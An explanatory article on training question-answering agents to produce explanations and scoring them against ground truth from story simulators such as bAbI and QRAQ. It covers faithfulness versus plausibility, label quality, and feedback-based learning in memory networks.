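# Training question-answering agents to explain their answers, and scoring the explanations against ground truth

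## Answers, explanations and the two separate questions about them

A question-answering agent is a machine-learning model that reads a text and a question about it and outputs an answer. Some agents also output an explanation, such as the sentences that support the answer or the reasoning steps that lead to it. Training or testing such an agent requires a correct answer and a correct explanation to compare its outputs against, and for most natural texts only a careful human reader can supply the explanation. Synthetic stories avoid this problem because the program that generates a story also records what happens in it, which gives both the correct answer to a question about the story and the correct explanation. The same program can then act as a scripted user that presents the story, replies to the agent by fixed rules, and scores the answer and the explanation separately. Rosenbaum, Gao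 and Klinger (2017) introduced this arrangement in *e-QRAQ*.

The stories are very plain. People move between rooms, pick things up and put them down:

1. Mary walks to the bathroom.
2. John walks to the hallway.
3. Mary walks to the office.

When asked "Where is Mary?", a competent agent answers "office" and gives sentence 3 as its explanation. Sentence 3 is the story's only supporting fact, meaning a sentence that a reader needs to answer the question. Sentence 2 is about someone else, and sentence 1 stopped being informative when Mary moved. The ground-truth explanation is the one that the story's generator marks as correct, here "sentence 3".

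### Four outcomes

The agent can get either output right or wrong, which makes four combinations.

| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | "Office", citing sentence 3 | "Office", citing sentence 2 |
| **Answer wrong** | "Hallway", citing sentence 3 | "Bathroom", citing sentence 1 |

In "bathroom, because of sentence 1", the explanation supports the answer but is wrong because it ignores a later event. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, draw a similar distinction between explanations that don't fit the answer they accompany and explanations that fit the answer but are irrelevant to the case. Correctness, as the table uses the term, depends on the story and not on the agent's answer.

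Language models sometimes give a wrong answer with a right explanation. *CLExEval* (2026), a study in which physicians annotated model reasoning about rare diagnostic cases, reports a 68.6% mismatch between reasoning and output, with the correct diagnosis present in the written reasoning but absent from the final answer. *TRACE* (2026), which scores the argument structure of model reasoning, also lists sound reasoning followed by the wrong final choice among its failure types. A developer who looked only at the answers would conclude that such a model had failed to work out the problem, and would probably try to fix the wrong thing.

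The right answer with a wrong explanation is more troublesome, because answer accuracy (the share of final answers that match the truth) counts it as a success. If a story has six rooms, a blind guess is right one time in six. An agent that correctly answers "office" but wrongly cites John's movements gives its user no reason to expect a correct answer next time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) gives the example of a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well on multiple-choice exams, but then meets a patient whose diagnosis depends on a subtle sign in the heart tracing.

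People also act on explanations and learn from them. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 participants to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. The AI advice was always correct, and only the explanation varied. Participants given correct explanations classified 92.5% of the buildings correctly, significantly more than the 86.0% for those given incorrect ones. But participants given advice without an explanation scored 87.9%, not significantly different from the incorrect-explanation group, so the damage during the task was modest. After the advice stopped, the correct-explanation group scored 72.5% and the incorrect-explanation group 63.3%, but this difference was not significant. The harm to understanding was clearer. When asked to describe the three styles in their own words, people who had read incorrect explanations did worse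 than people who had read none.

Cabitza and colleagues found a larger effect on logic puzzles. They gave 22 master's students advice on 19 puzzles. The advice was right on 13 of them, with sound explanations for seven and misleading explanations for six. The students were significantly less accurate on the six with misleading explanations than on the seven with sound ones, but their confidence did not differ significantly. The study is small and exploratory, and because the two conditions used different puzzles, some of the gap in accuracy may reflect difficulty.

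In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a user study of AI advice, explanations did not measurably change how often people overrode incorrect advice. People did so 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Explanations did raise the rate at which people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. If readers cannot be relied on to catch wrong answers, there is a good case for checking against ground truth before the answers reach them.

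### Three questions

Such a record can settle whether the answer is correct and whether the explanation is correct for the problem, but it doesn't settle whether the explanation describes what the model did.

Suppose an agent has learned to answer every question with the last room mentioned in the story, and a separate part of it has learned to explain each answer by citing the last sentence that contains the name in the question. On Mary's story, the agent outputs "office" and sentence 3. Both match the ground truth, but the explanation misrepresents how the agent got its answer, because the answer didn't depend on who went to the office. If a fourth sentence is added in which John walks to the garden, the agent answers "garden" and still cites sentence 3.

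The opposite can also happen. If an agent reads only sentence 1, answers "bathroom" and cites sentence 1, its answer and explanation are both wrong about the story, but the explanation accurately describes how the agent reached its answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their guidelines in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* exclude human-provided correct labels from any test of faithfulness, because the labels show what the model *should* do, and a method for explaining models ought to work as well on incorrect predictions as on correct ones. In the bathroom example, comparing the explanation with the labels would lower the score of a faithful explanation.

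They also rule out user performance as a test, using an invented example. In it, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decided.

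A simulator's ground truth is exact and doesn't depend on human prejudice about how a model ought to reason, which makes the scores for answers and explanations more trustworthy. But however precisely it records Mary's story, it contains no information about the computation inside the agent.

Some recent work treats these questions separately. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, study small language models on synthetic arithmetic problems, where a program can check every step of a trace, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. They assess whether the answer was correct and, separately, whether the trace was a valid derivation of it. They state that their experiments do not measure faithfulness, and that an invalid trace does not rule out useful internal reasoning. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating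 Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, make similar distinctions in medicine. Under their rubric, a correct answer with materially invalid reasoning should score poorly on reasoning, and no score counts as direct evidence of the model's internal process. Testing faithfulness requires a different experiment, in which the researcher changes the input or the explanation and observes what happens to the output.

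### The bAbI tasks

The standard source of stories with known supporting facts is bAbI, a set of 20 tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook AI Research presented in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). Each task tests one skill. Mary's story follows the pattern of the first task, which needs one supporting fact. The second task needs two. To locate a football, the agent must combine the sentence in which John picks it up with the sentence that places John in the playground. Other tasks cover counting, negation, simple deduction and finding a path between rooms.

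The data comes from a simulated world of people, objects and locations, much like an old text adventure game. The simulation tracks where the people and objects are and who is carrying what. Characters act through commands such as *go*, *get* and *drop*, but they can't drop an object they don't hold or walk to a place that isn't connected to where they are. A simple grammar turns a sequence of these commands into an English story and varies the wording, so that *get* can become "picked up" or "grabbed". The program answers a question by looking up the current state of the world. The text, the answer and the supporting facts all come from the same run, so nobody has to annotate anything.

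The drawback is that the language is very small, with a vocabulary of about 150 words. A task typically involves four people, six locations and three objects. Weston and colleagues present the tasks as a complement to real data, not a substitute for it.

They distinguish weak supervision, where a model sees only questions and answers during training, from strong supervision, where it also sees which sentences are the supporting facts. No model sees the supporting facts at test time. With 1,000 training questions per task, their best strongly supervised model averaged 93% accuracy over the 20 tasks, while a standard recurrent network that learned from answers alone averaged 49%. Those two models also differ in architecture, so the gap may not be due to supervision alone. *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (2025) compares levels of supervision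 on the same model. On the two-fact task, the model reached 39.5% from answers alone, about 74% when 1% of the training examples included supporting facts, and 99.6% when all of them did.

The labels are therefore very valuable, but Weston and colleagues count their use as a weakness of their own models, calling it a far stronger form of supervision "than is typically realistic". The simulator generates the labels automatically. For other texts, somebody must read each one and mark the relevant sentences for each question. Rosenbaum and colleagues add that labelling explanations in bulk is tedious and hard to delegate to unskilled annotators. A method that needs many such labels will work on synthetic stories but may have no training data elsewhere.

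The simplest bAbI tasks have long been easy for models to answer. Two other models in the 2025 comparison reached 95% or more on both the one-fact and the two-fact task after training on answers alone. *BABILong* (2024) made the stories hard again by scattering their sentences through long stretches of unrelated text. The original stories appeal to researchers working on explanations because they come with their supporting facts identified, not because they are hard.

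### Two ways of training, and an early model

In supervised learning, each training example includes a target, the output the model should produce. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a loss function measures how far it was from the target. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the correct answer is "office" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The training procedure calculates how each of the model's parameters affects the loss, adjusts them all slightly to lower it, and repeats this over many examples. An explanation can have its own target, which adds a second loss, and the designer then has to decide how to combine the two.

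Reinforcement learning trains an agent without target outputs. The agent has a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in a situation $s$. It draws an action from the policy and receives a reward, a single number that rates the action without indicating what would have been better. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the expected reward, which makes actions with higher rewards more probable. This suits tasks in which the agent must act over several turns, for instance by asking for missing information before it answers. However, the agent learns only what the reward measures. If the reward depends on the answer alone, "office, because of sentence 3" and "office, because of sentence 2" receive the same reward. Puduppully and colleagues point out that prominent recipes for training reasoning models work largely in this way. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero,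 a language model from 2025, was rewarded for correct answers and proper formatting, but not directly for the content of its reasoning traces. A scripted user can instead give two rewards, one for the action and one for the explanation.

The model behind the earliest experiments of this kind is the end-to-end memory network of Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*. It stores each sentence $i$ of the story as a vector $m_i$, a list of numbers that it computes from the sentence's words and its position in the story. The question becomes a vector $u$ in the same way. The network then compares the question with every sentence and turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

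$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(u^{\top} m_i)$$

Each sentence also has a second vector $c_i$, and the network reads from its memory by taking the weighted sum $o = \sum_i p_i c_i$. It adds $o$ to $u$ and uses the result as a new question for another pass over the same sentences. Each pass is a "hop". After the last hop, a final layer converts the sum into probabilities over possible answers. Every step is smooth, so ordinary supervised training can adjust the whole network from questions and answers alone.

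The hops matter when a question needs more than one fact. On the two-fact task, with 1,000 training examples per task, the network got 62.0% of the answers wrong with one hop and 14.0% wrong with three. In one story, John takes some milk and later moves to the hallway, and the question is where the milk is. The network put a weight of 0.88 on the sentence about taking the milk in the first hop and 1.00 in the second, then put all its weight on the sentence about the hallway in the third. These sentences are the two supporting facts, and they were not labelled as such in training.

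Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating such weights as the agent's explanation. They regard a method's inherent interpretability as a claim that needs to be verified, and they cite attention as a method whose faithfulness later work has called into doubt. A large weight shows that a sentence's vector made up most of the sum $o$, but not what the later layers did with that sum. Rosenbaum and colleagues gave the network a second output that produces the explanation, instead of using the weights.

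## Making stories whose correct explanations are known

The answer to a bAbI question always follows from the text, but the stories Rosenbaum and colleagues used are incomplete. They come from QRAQ (Query, Reason and Answer Questions), a generator that Guo, Klinger and colleagues published earlier in 2017. QRAQ hides some of the names in a story, and the agent has to decide whether it can answer anyway or should ask for one of them. A correct explanation of that decision states what the agent can and can't infer at that point, so the generator has to calculate this for the explanation to be scored against.

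### The QRAQ generator

A QRAQ problem starts with context sentences that place people in rooms. Event sentences then describe, in order, what the people do, and a question asks where a person or an object ended up. The generator replaces some of the names in the events with variables. In ordinary text, a transcription error or a word like "somebody" might leave the same kind of gap.

In one of Rosenbaum and colleagues' examples, Hannah and Emma start in the office, John in the park, and Bob and George in the square. Hannah picks up a gift. Five moves follow:

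1. $v$: office to park
2. $w$: park to bank
3. $x$: office to square
4. Emma: square to bank
5. $y$: square to bank

The question is where the gift is. At the first move, $v$ could be Hannah or Emma. But Emma leaves the square in the fourth move, and she can only have got there in the third, so $x$ is Emma and $v$ is Hannah. Both variables are *deducible*, meaning their values follow from the story, so asking for them wastes a turn. The variable $y$ is *irrelevant* because it stands for Bob or George, and neither of them has the gift. The last variable, $w$, stands for John or Hannah. If it is John, the gift is still in the park, but if it is Hannah, she has taken the gift to the bank, and $v$ and $w$ are *aliases*, two variables for the same person. So $w$ is *relevant*, meaning that learning its value would shrink the possible-answer set, the set of answers consistent with everything the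 agent knows.

The generator knows who $w$ is, because it removed the name. It can't simply use that knowledge as the explanation, though, since the agent doesn't have it. The correct explanation depends on every way of filling in the variables that makes a coherent story and agrees with the replies so far. Call this set of fillings $W$, and let $\mathrm{ans}(\omega)$ be the answer under the filling $\omega$. The possible-answer set is then

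$$A(W) = \{\mathrm{ans}(\omega) : \omega \in W\}$$

and a variable $z$ is relevant if it could still have some value $c$ that would rule out an answer:

$$A(\{\omega \in W : \omega(z) = c\}) \subsetneq A(W)$$

### A problem with three hidden names

Suppose Joe and Bob are in the kitchen and Hannah is on the patio. Then $v$ goes from the kitchen to the garage, $w$ goes from the kitchen to the patio, and $x$ goes from the patio to the pantry. Where is Joe?

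There are 27 ways to fill the three variables with the three names, but only four make sense. Joe and Bob are the only people in the kitchen, so one of them is $v$ and the other is $w$. By the last move, only Hannah and $w$ are on the patio, so $x$ must be one of them.

| $v$ | $w$ | $x$ | Joe is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe | Bob | Hannah | the garage |
| Joe | Bob | Bob | the garage |
| Bob | Joe | Hannah | the patio |
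| Bob | Joe | Joe | the pantry |

The possible-answer set at the start is therefore garage, patio and pantry. All three variables are relevant, because each has at least one value that would rule something out. What happens next depends on which variable the agent asks about and on the reply:

| The agent learns | Possible answers | Relevant variables |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | garage, patio, pantry | $v$, $w$, $x$ |
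| $v$ is Joe, or $w$ is Bob | garage | none |
| $v$ is Bob, or $w$ is Joe | patio, pantry | $x$ |
| $x$ is Hannah | garage, patio | $v$, $w$ |
| $x$ is Bob | garage | none |
| $x$ is Joe | pantry | none |

The row for "$x$ is Bob" requires reasoning backward. Bob can only have left the patio if he had gone there first, so $w$ is Bob, and Joe must be the one who moved to the garage. Two rows leave the answer open. If $v$ is Bob, the agent can deduce that $w$ is Joe and needs to ask only about $x$. If $x$ is Hannah, knowing either of the other two variables is enough to determine the answer.

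The problem's query graph is a diagram of this, with a node for each state of knowledge and an arrow for each reply. The *depth* of a problem is the number of relevant queries needed to reach an answer. Joe's story takes one or two queries. If the four fillings are equally likely, the average is 1.5 whichever variable the agent asks about first.

An agent that answers "garage" immediately will be right half the time. The graph shows that this is a guess, because two other answers were still possible, and a scripted user can tell the agent that it guessed.

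### What form the explanation takes

Suppose the agent has learned that $v$ is Bob and now asks about $x$. It could explain this query with a set of entities, giving patio and pantry as the possible answers or $x$ as the relevant variable. A program can check this exactly, because only one set is correct. But "patio, pantry" doesn't tell a reader why the garage was ruled out.

A set of sentences, such as bAbI's supporting facts, is just as easy to compare with a label. It shows which part of the story matters but not how the sentences combine. *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) adds some of that missing structure. Its explanations consist of one sentence that contains the answer, the phrases in that sentence that refer to the same things as phrases in the question, and a pattern by which the sentence implies the answer. For a question about who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*,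 the pattern is that whoever "wrote and directed" the film must have written it. Each part can be right or wrong separately, so a low score also shows where the explanation fails.

A trace sets out the whole inference: $v$ is Bob, so Joe went to the patio, so $x$ is Hannah or Joe, so Joe is on the patio or in the pantry. If the trace uses a fixed notation, a program can check every step against the rules of the simulated world. If the trace is in ordinary English, it must first be translated into that notation, which can introduce errors.

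Free-text explanations can be the most informative, but they are the hardest to score. Rosenbaum and colleagues' simulator produces explanations in English, for example that Maria can't be in the boudoir because the person who went there was Silvia. The simulator's sentence is certain to be correct, but an agent could give the same reason in different words and be penalised if the wording were compared. Rosenbaum and colleagues trained the agent only on the sets of entities in their experiments.

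### Where the ground truth comes from

Because a simulator produces the labels with almost no effort, QRAQ could include several datasets of 100,000 problems each. The labels are correct by construction, but only under the simulator's rules, some of which don't appear in the stories. For example, a reader has to assume that people stay where they are unless the text describes a move, and that a gift moves with the person carrying it. A bug in the generator would also put the same mistake into every story it affects.

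The larger problem is that such stories leave out difficulties that arise with real questions. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) trains models to ask for missing premises in maths problems made by deleting conditions from complete ones. Its stated limitations include that deletion may leave artefacts in the text and covers only a few kinds of missing information. The simulated user also always supplies the right premise when asked, whereas a real person might be unsure or refuse. QRAQ has the same weaknesses. Its variables replace names and so mark where information is missing, which ordinary sentences rarely do.

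*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known collection of human-labelled explanations. Online workers read pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and, for each pair, wrote a question that needed both paragraphs, along with the answer and the sentences that determined it. Their 112,779 questions use much more natural language than a simulator's.

The workers didn't always follow the instructions. Yang and colleagues sampled questions from the most productive workers and set aside all 18,089 questions by those whose sampled questions overwhelmingly needed only one paragraph. They drew the development set from the harder remaining questions, and in a manual check, 92% of its questions needed several steps.

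The marked sentences are also not always necessary. One question asks for the former band of a member of Mother Love Bone who died just before the release of the album "Apple". The label lists five sentences, including one that contains little beyond the fact that Mother Love Bone was a rock band formed in Seattle in 1987. An agent that left this sentence out would score lower, even though its explanation would arguably be better.

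Experts are more careful, but they are expensive and still disagree. *QED* contains explanations that three of its authors wrote for about 9,000 existing questions with answers. They judged 10% of the original answers to be wrong. Of the remaining questions, 23% had no valid explanation under their scheme, typically because the answer depended on more than one sentence. When all three annotated the same 100 examples, they agreed on average 73.9% of the time about whether an example had a wrong answer, a correct answer with no valid explanation, or a correct answer with a valid one. This disagreement limits what can be concluded from a difference of a few points between two agents' scores on such data.

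Some of the errors that models appear to make come from underspecified questions. The title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) is a real question from a widely used dataset, and it doesn't specify which championship, which year or what counts as rich. When the researchers rewrote such questions to be specific and kept the original answers, models' scores consistently rose.

People can also write out the structure of a problem and let a program work out the label. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) did this in *QuestBench* for school maths problems with one missing fact. They asked annotators to solve each complete problem and discarded those that the annotators found ambiguous or answered differently from the original. Three annotators then translated each remaining problem into variables and equations, and a program discarded any translation that didn't lead to the right answer.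 A program can then calculate from the correct equations which missing value the solver needs. The work took 21 annotators, paid average rates of $27 to $55 an hour.

A language model can write a question, its answer and the supporting evidence together, and the same model or a different one can then discard the items it finds faulty. This is inexpensive and works on almost any text. Unlike a simulator, though, the model has no separate record of what is true. If it misreads a passage when writing an item, the label is wrong, and a filtering model with the same weakness will miss the error. Filtering can also remove good questions that are hard, because models disagree about those too.

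Developers can filter a test set more strictly than a training set. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses an automatic pipeline to produce problems with missing or conflicting premises. Its training set has 120,000 problems, while its test set has only 274, which passed through several stages of filtering. I expect generated labels to be the worst of the three sources for a story task when a simulator is available, but a long legal or medical document may have no simulator, and careful annotation may cost too much.

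### More than one correct explanation

Even a perfect simulator can produce an unfair label if it records only one of several correct explanations. In *tExplain*, Cabalar, Dorsey and colleagues built a system that turns a short story into a logic program, adds commonsense rules about actions such as moving and picking things up, and derives each answer together with its reasons. It answered every question correctly on the bAbI tasks they tested.

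In one of the stories, Daniel goes to the bedroom (sentence 1), picks up an apple there (sentence 2) and later puts it down (sentence 6). In between, Mary and John move around elsewhere. When asked where the apple is, tExplain outputs "bedroom" with two reasons. The first is that Daniel picked up the apple in the bedroom and hasn't moved since (sentences 1 and 2). The second is that he was in the bedroom when he put it down (sentences 1 and 6). Both reasons are sound, but bAbI's label contains only sentences 1 and 6.

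An agent that cites sentences 1 and 2 therefore fails an exact comparison. With partial credit for each matching sentence, it gets one of two right. An agent that cites sentences 1 and 3 gets the same score, although sentence 3 is about Mary going to the bathroom, so the score doesn't distinguish a correct alternative from an explanation that is half irrelevant. Training on this label would also push the agent towards citing the place where somebody put the object down, which is a convention of the dataset and not a better reason.

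If the generator can list every minimal explanation, as tExplain does here, one fix is to compare the agent's output with the closest one. Another is to ask the agent for something with only one correct value. In Joe's story, the agent has three good first questions, but only one correct set of relevant variables and one correct possible-answer set. QRAQ's explanations use this second approach, but they give the reader less information.

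*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether the agent has enough information, without prescribing which information, in problems with several missing facts. It defines a minimal sufficient set as a smallest set of unknowns that, once known, would determine the answer whatever their values, and calls its size $k$. Joe's story has $k = 2$ and two such sets, $\{v, x\}$ and $\{w, x\}$. Among the paper's logic puzzles, 96.8% have more than one such set, with an average of about eight.

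Their main measure, final sufficiency, is whether the facts the agent collected determine the answer, regardless of which set those facts came from. The choice of reference set still has some influence, because they designate one set per puzzle and forbid the agent to ask for the alternatives. To measure this influence, they drew new reference sets and retested four models on the puzzles with three missing facts. Final sufficiency changed by at most 7.2 percentage points, and most of the changes were no larger than the differences between repeated runs.

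### How well current models notice what is missing

QuestBench gives a model an incomplete problem and a list of possible questions, and the model must choose one whose answer would make the problem solvable. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, the right question is how many she had at first. Li and colleagues call such problems underspecified and distinguish them from ambiguous problems, which have several readings that are each solvable. By this distinction, the stories that Rosenbaum and colleagues call ambiguous are underspecified.

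The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview, chose the right question on 98% of the maths problems written as equations and 91% of those written in words. On logic puzzles, which give a list of rules about an imaginary person called Alice, it scored 49.9%. A simple search program that worked through the rules to a depth of ten steps scored 99.8%. When Li and colleagues kept only the puzzles that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, its score at choosing the question barely changed, so the models weren't failing because they couldn't do the logic.

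Some newer models do much better on these puzzles. Huang and colleagues extended QuestBench to several missing facts and let the models ask for them one at a time. GPT-5 collected enough information every time with one fact missing, and in 95.5% of cases with three missing. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 94.5% to 40.5%. It still gave the right answer 67.5% of the time with three facts missing, so measuring only answer accuracy would miss many of its guesses. The ranking changed on a set of problems about gene regulation, where Gemini 3.1 Pro collected enough information in about 90% of cases with four values missing and GPT-5 did so in 51% to 63%. The models got close to perfect scores on the extended maths problems.

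GPT-5 was much worse at describing what it lacked. Asked how many facts were missing from a logic puzzle, it was right 93.5% of the time when the answer was one, but only 25.5% when the answer was three. When told that three were missing and asked to name them, it gave exactly the reference set in 16.5% of cases. Part of this gap comes from the tasks, since a model in a dialogue sees each reply before choosing its next question and can succeed even if some questions are unnecessary. GPT-5 kept asking questions after it had enough information in 81.5% of the three-fact dialogues. The result is still a problem for judging an agent's explanations by its actions, because an agent can reliably get the information it needs without being able to say in advance what that information is.

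In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared smaller open models with people on QuestBench's maths problems and a second, more varied benchmark. The models were worse than the 83 participants at recognising questions they couldn't answer. They usually identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning, but continued anyway. Versions of the same models without the extra reasoning training were better at declining to answer, which suggests that this training taught the models to keep working towards an answer.

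No model in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* did well on all six kinds of gap tested. Several handled a deleted number relatively easily but had much more trouble with a disrupted qualifier. Deleting a number is also one of the simplest ways to make a problem incomplete, so benchmarks built that way probably overstate how well models handle incomplete problems.

Asking the right question doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, labelled every turn of 423 incomplete conversations according to whether the model had enough information yet. They then used a detector that reads the model's internal activity to decide when the model should ask a simulated user for clarification. The results were close to those with perfect detection, but not reliably better than letting the model respond as usual. Most of the remaining failures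 happened because the models used the clarification badly. On Huang and colleagues' logic puzzles, by contrast, models that received all the missing facts usually answered correctly. This may be because a fact about Alice fits directly into a listed rule, while a clarification in a conversation has to be combined with everything said before it.

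## Writing the scripted user and its feedback

Once a generator can work out what the agent is able to infer at each point in a story, the scripted user has to turn this into replies, training targets and scores. Rosenbaum and colleagues describe the exchange between user and agent as a loop. Slightly simplified, it runs:

```
the user presents the state S (at first, the story and the question)
repeat until the agent gives an answer:
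    the agent chooses an action a and an explanation e
    in supervised training:
        the user comments on a and e
        the user supplies the correct action a* and explanation e*
        the agent trains on S, a* and e*
    in reinforcement learning:
        the user comments on a and e
        the user supplies two rewards, r_a for a and r_e for e
        the agent trains on S, r_a and r_e
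    the user scores a against a*, and separately scores e against e*
    S becomes the state that follows a
```

In supervised training the agent receives the explanation it should have given, while in reinforcement learning it receives only two numbers, and the loop doesn't specify how large they should be or how to combine them. Rosenbaum and colleagues used supervised training in their own experiments. The scoring step is the same in both modes and also runs during testing, when the training steps are skipped, so scores can be compared between agents trained in different ways.

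When several queries are equally good, as at the start of Joe's story, the scripted user has to accept a query about any relevant variable as correct.

### Comments and states

The simulator produces two kinds of explanation, and the agent can learn to output either. The first describes the full state, which consists of the possible answers and the relevant variables. The generator derives both from the fillings that are still consistent. The second is a comment in English on the agent's latest move, and what it says depends on which of five cases applies.

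| The agent's move | The user's comment |
|---|---|
| Asks about a variable that isn't in the story | The variable doesn't occur in the problem |
| Asks about an irrelevant variable | Why the person in the question can't be the one behind that variable |
| Asks about a relevant variable | Its value, and what the agent can now infer |
| Answers when only one answer is possible | Right or wrong, with the correct answer if wrong |
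| Answers when several answers are possible | That this was a guess, with the relevant variables and the possible answers |

These rules, at least as the paper describes them, don't cover variables whose values the agent could have deduced, so a designer would need a sixth rule for them. Suppose the agent in Joe's story has learned that $v$ is Bob and then asks about $w$. The query is useless, because $w$ can only be Joe. But the comment for an irrelevant variable would be that Joe can't be $w$, which is false.

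The rule about guesses matters most for separating good reasoning from luck. In one of Rosenbaum and colleagues' episodes, Paul and Charles start in the attic and Maria in the cellar. Maria goes to the terrace, $V_4$ goes from the attic to the porch, and Maria goes on to the boudoir. The question is where Charles is. He is on the porch if he is $V_4$ and in the attic if Paul is $V_4$, so there are two possible answers and $V_4$ is the only relevant variable.

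The agent asks about $V_1$. The user replies that this didn't help because the story contains no $V_1$, and the state doesn't change. The agent then answers that Charles is on the porch. The user replies that this was correct but a guess, because Charles could still have been in either room.

Scoring only the final answer would count this episode as a success, even though the agent made a meaningless query and then guessed between two answers. To detect the guess, the user needs the set of possible answers as well as the true answer. If the agent had given "attic, porch" as its explanation, the explanation would have been correct and would have warned a reader not to rely on the answer.

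### Ten kinds of feedback

Rosenbaum and colleagues did not train on the English comments, leaving that for later work. Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, had already tested whether a model can learn from a teacher's comments. The model was an end-to-end memory network, and the stories came from the bAbI task in which a single sentence is enough to determine the answer. After each answer, a scripted teacher gave one of ten kinds of feedback.

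The answers in the training data didn't come from the network. Weston generated them with a fixed policy that was right 50%, 10% or 1% of the time, so that every learning strategy had the same material to work with. There were four strategies:

- Imitation copies every answer in the data, right or wrong.
- Reward-based imitation copies only the answers that earned a reward, a signal separate from the teacher's words.
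- Forward prediction ignores the rewards and learns to predict what the teacher will reply.
- The last strategy combines forward prediction with reward-based imitation.

With a policy that was right only 1% of the time, the networks reached these accuracies (in %) on new questions:

| Feedback | Imitation | Reward-based imitation | Forward prediction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's answers to copy | 100 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
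| Yes or no | 21 | 91 | 30 | 96 |
| The correct answer after a mistake | 25 | 92 | 99 | 98 |
| A hint after a mistake ("they are downstairs") | 22 | 90 | 66 | 100 |
| A supporting fact after a mistake | 27 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| The correct answer, half the rewards missing | 22 | 59 | 99 | 99 |
| The correct answer, no rewards | 19 | 29 | 99 | 99 |
| An expert's answers mixed with yes or no | 82 | 98 | 67 | 97 |
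| The correct answer, if the learner asks for help | 22 | 83 | 21 | 84 |
| A supporting fact, if the learner asks for help | 26 | 84 | 48 | 91 |

Forward prediction reached 30% with yes-or-no feedback and 100% with supporting facts. When 99% of the answers are wrong, a network can predict yes-or-no feedback almost perfectly by always expecting "no", without reading the story. A teacher that gives supporting facts replies to each mistake with something like "No, because John moved to the bathroom". To predict that reply, the network has to find the sentence that answers the question, so frequent mistakes give it more to learn from. Reward-based imitation cannot learn from the facts, and scored 91% with yes-or-no feedback and 83% with supporting facts. The combined strategy scored 96% and 100%.

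### Learning by predicting the reply

It isn't obvious that predicting somebody else's reply should teach a network to answer questions. Weston's network first reads the story and question as usual, which gives a vector $u$. It then compares $u$ with a vector $y_i$ for each candidate answer and computes

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(u^{\top} y_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i\, y_i + p_a\, \beta$$

where $a$ is the answer that the teacher is replying to and $\beta$ is a learned vector that marks it. From $o$ and $u$, the network predicts the teacher's reply.

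Suppose that Mary is in the kitchen and the network gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.9 and "garden" 0.02. Then $o$ contains $0.9\beta$ if the answer in the data was "kitchen", but only $0.02\beta$ if it was "garden". The amount of $\beta$ helps to predict whether the reply will be positive only if the network has put most of its probability on the right answer. Training the network to predict the replies therefore pushes it to do so, without any label marking "yes" as better than "no". After training, Weston removed the added layers and took the candidate with the highest $p_i$ as the network's answer.

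Forward prediction works less well when the mistakes in the data follow a pattern. In the main experiments, the policy chose evenly among the wrong answers. Weston also tried a policy that was right half the time. When it was wrong, it answered "bathroom" in half of the cases and guessed in the rest. With yes-or-no feedback, forward prediction's accuracy fell from 93% to 68%. Agents in training usually make some mistakes more often than others, so the lower figure is probably more realistic.

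Weston scored only the answers. The supporting facts came from the teacher, and the network output no explanations when tested. The layers that Weston removed had learned to predict which fact the teacher would cite. This is close to explaining an answer, but Weston didn't evaluate those predictions. The results therefore show that explanations can be useful for training, but they don't show that a network trained on them can explain its own answers.

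The benefit also depends on how much of the answer a fact reveals. For example, "John moved to the bathroom" contains the answer to "Where is John?". On a much larger set of questions about films, again with a policy that was right 1% of the time, forward prediction reached 33% accuracy with supporting facts as feedback and 58% with correct answers.

### From scripts to people

Weston's data stayed the same as the network improved. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) let the learner answer the questions itself, trained it on the teacher's replies, and then had it answer a new round. The teacher gave the correct answer after each mistake and rewarded half of the correct answers.

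Over six rounds on the bAbI stories, forward prediction scored 99%, 96%, 100%, 30%, 100% and 29%. By the third round the learner made almost no mistakes, so nearly all the replies it trained on next were positive, and it learned to predict the same reply every time. Its accuracy fell to 30% in the fourth round, but the new mistakes brought back negative replies, and it recovered in the fifth. Balancing the training data across the different replies kept accuracy at 97% or above. Replacing half of the learner's answers with random ones also worked, but replacing a quarter didn't prevent a fall to 26%. Even when every scripted reply is correct, an agent can stop learning from the replies once its answers no longer produce varied ones.

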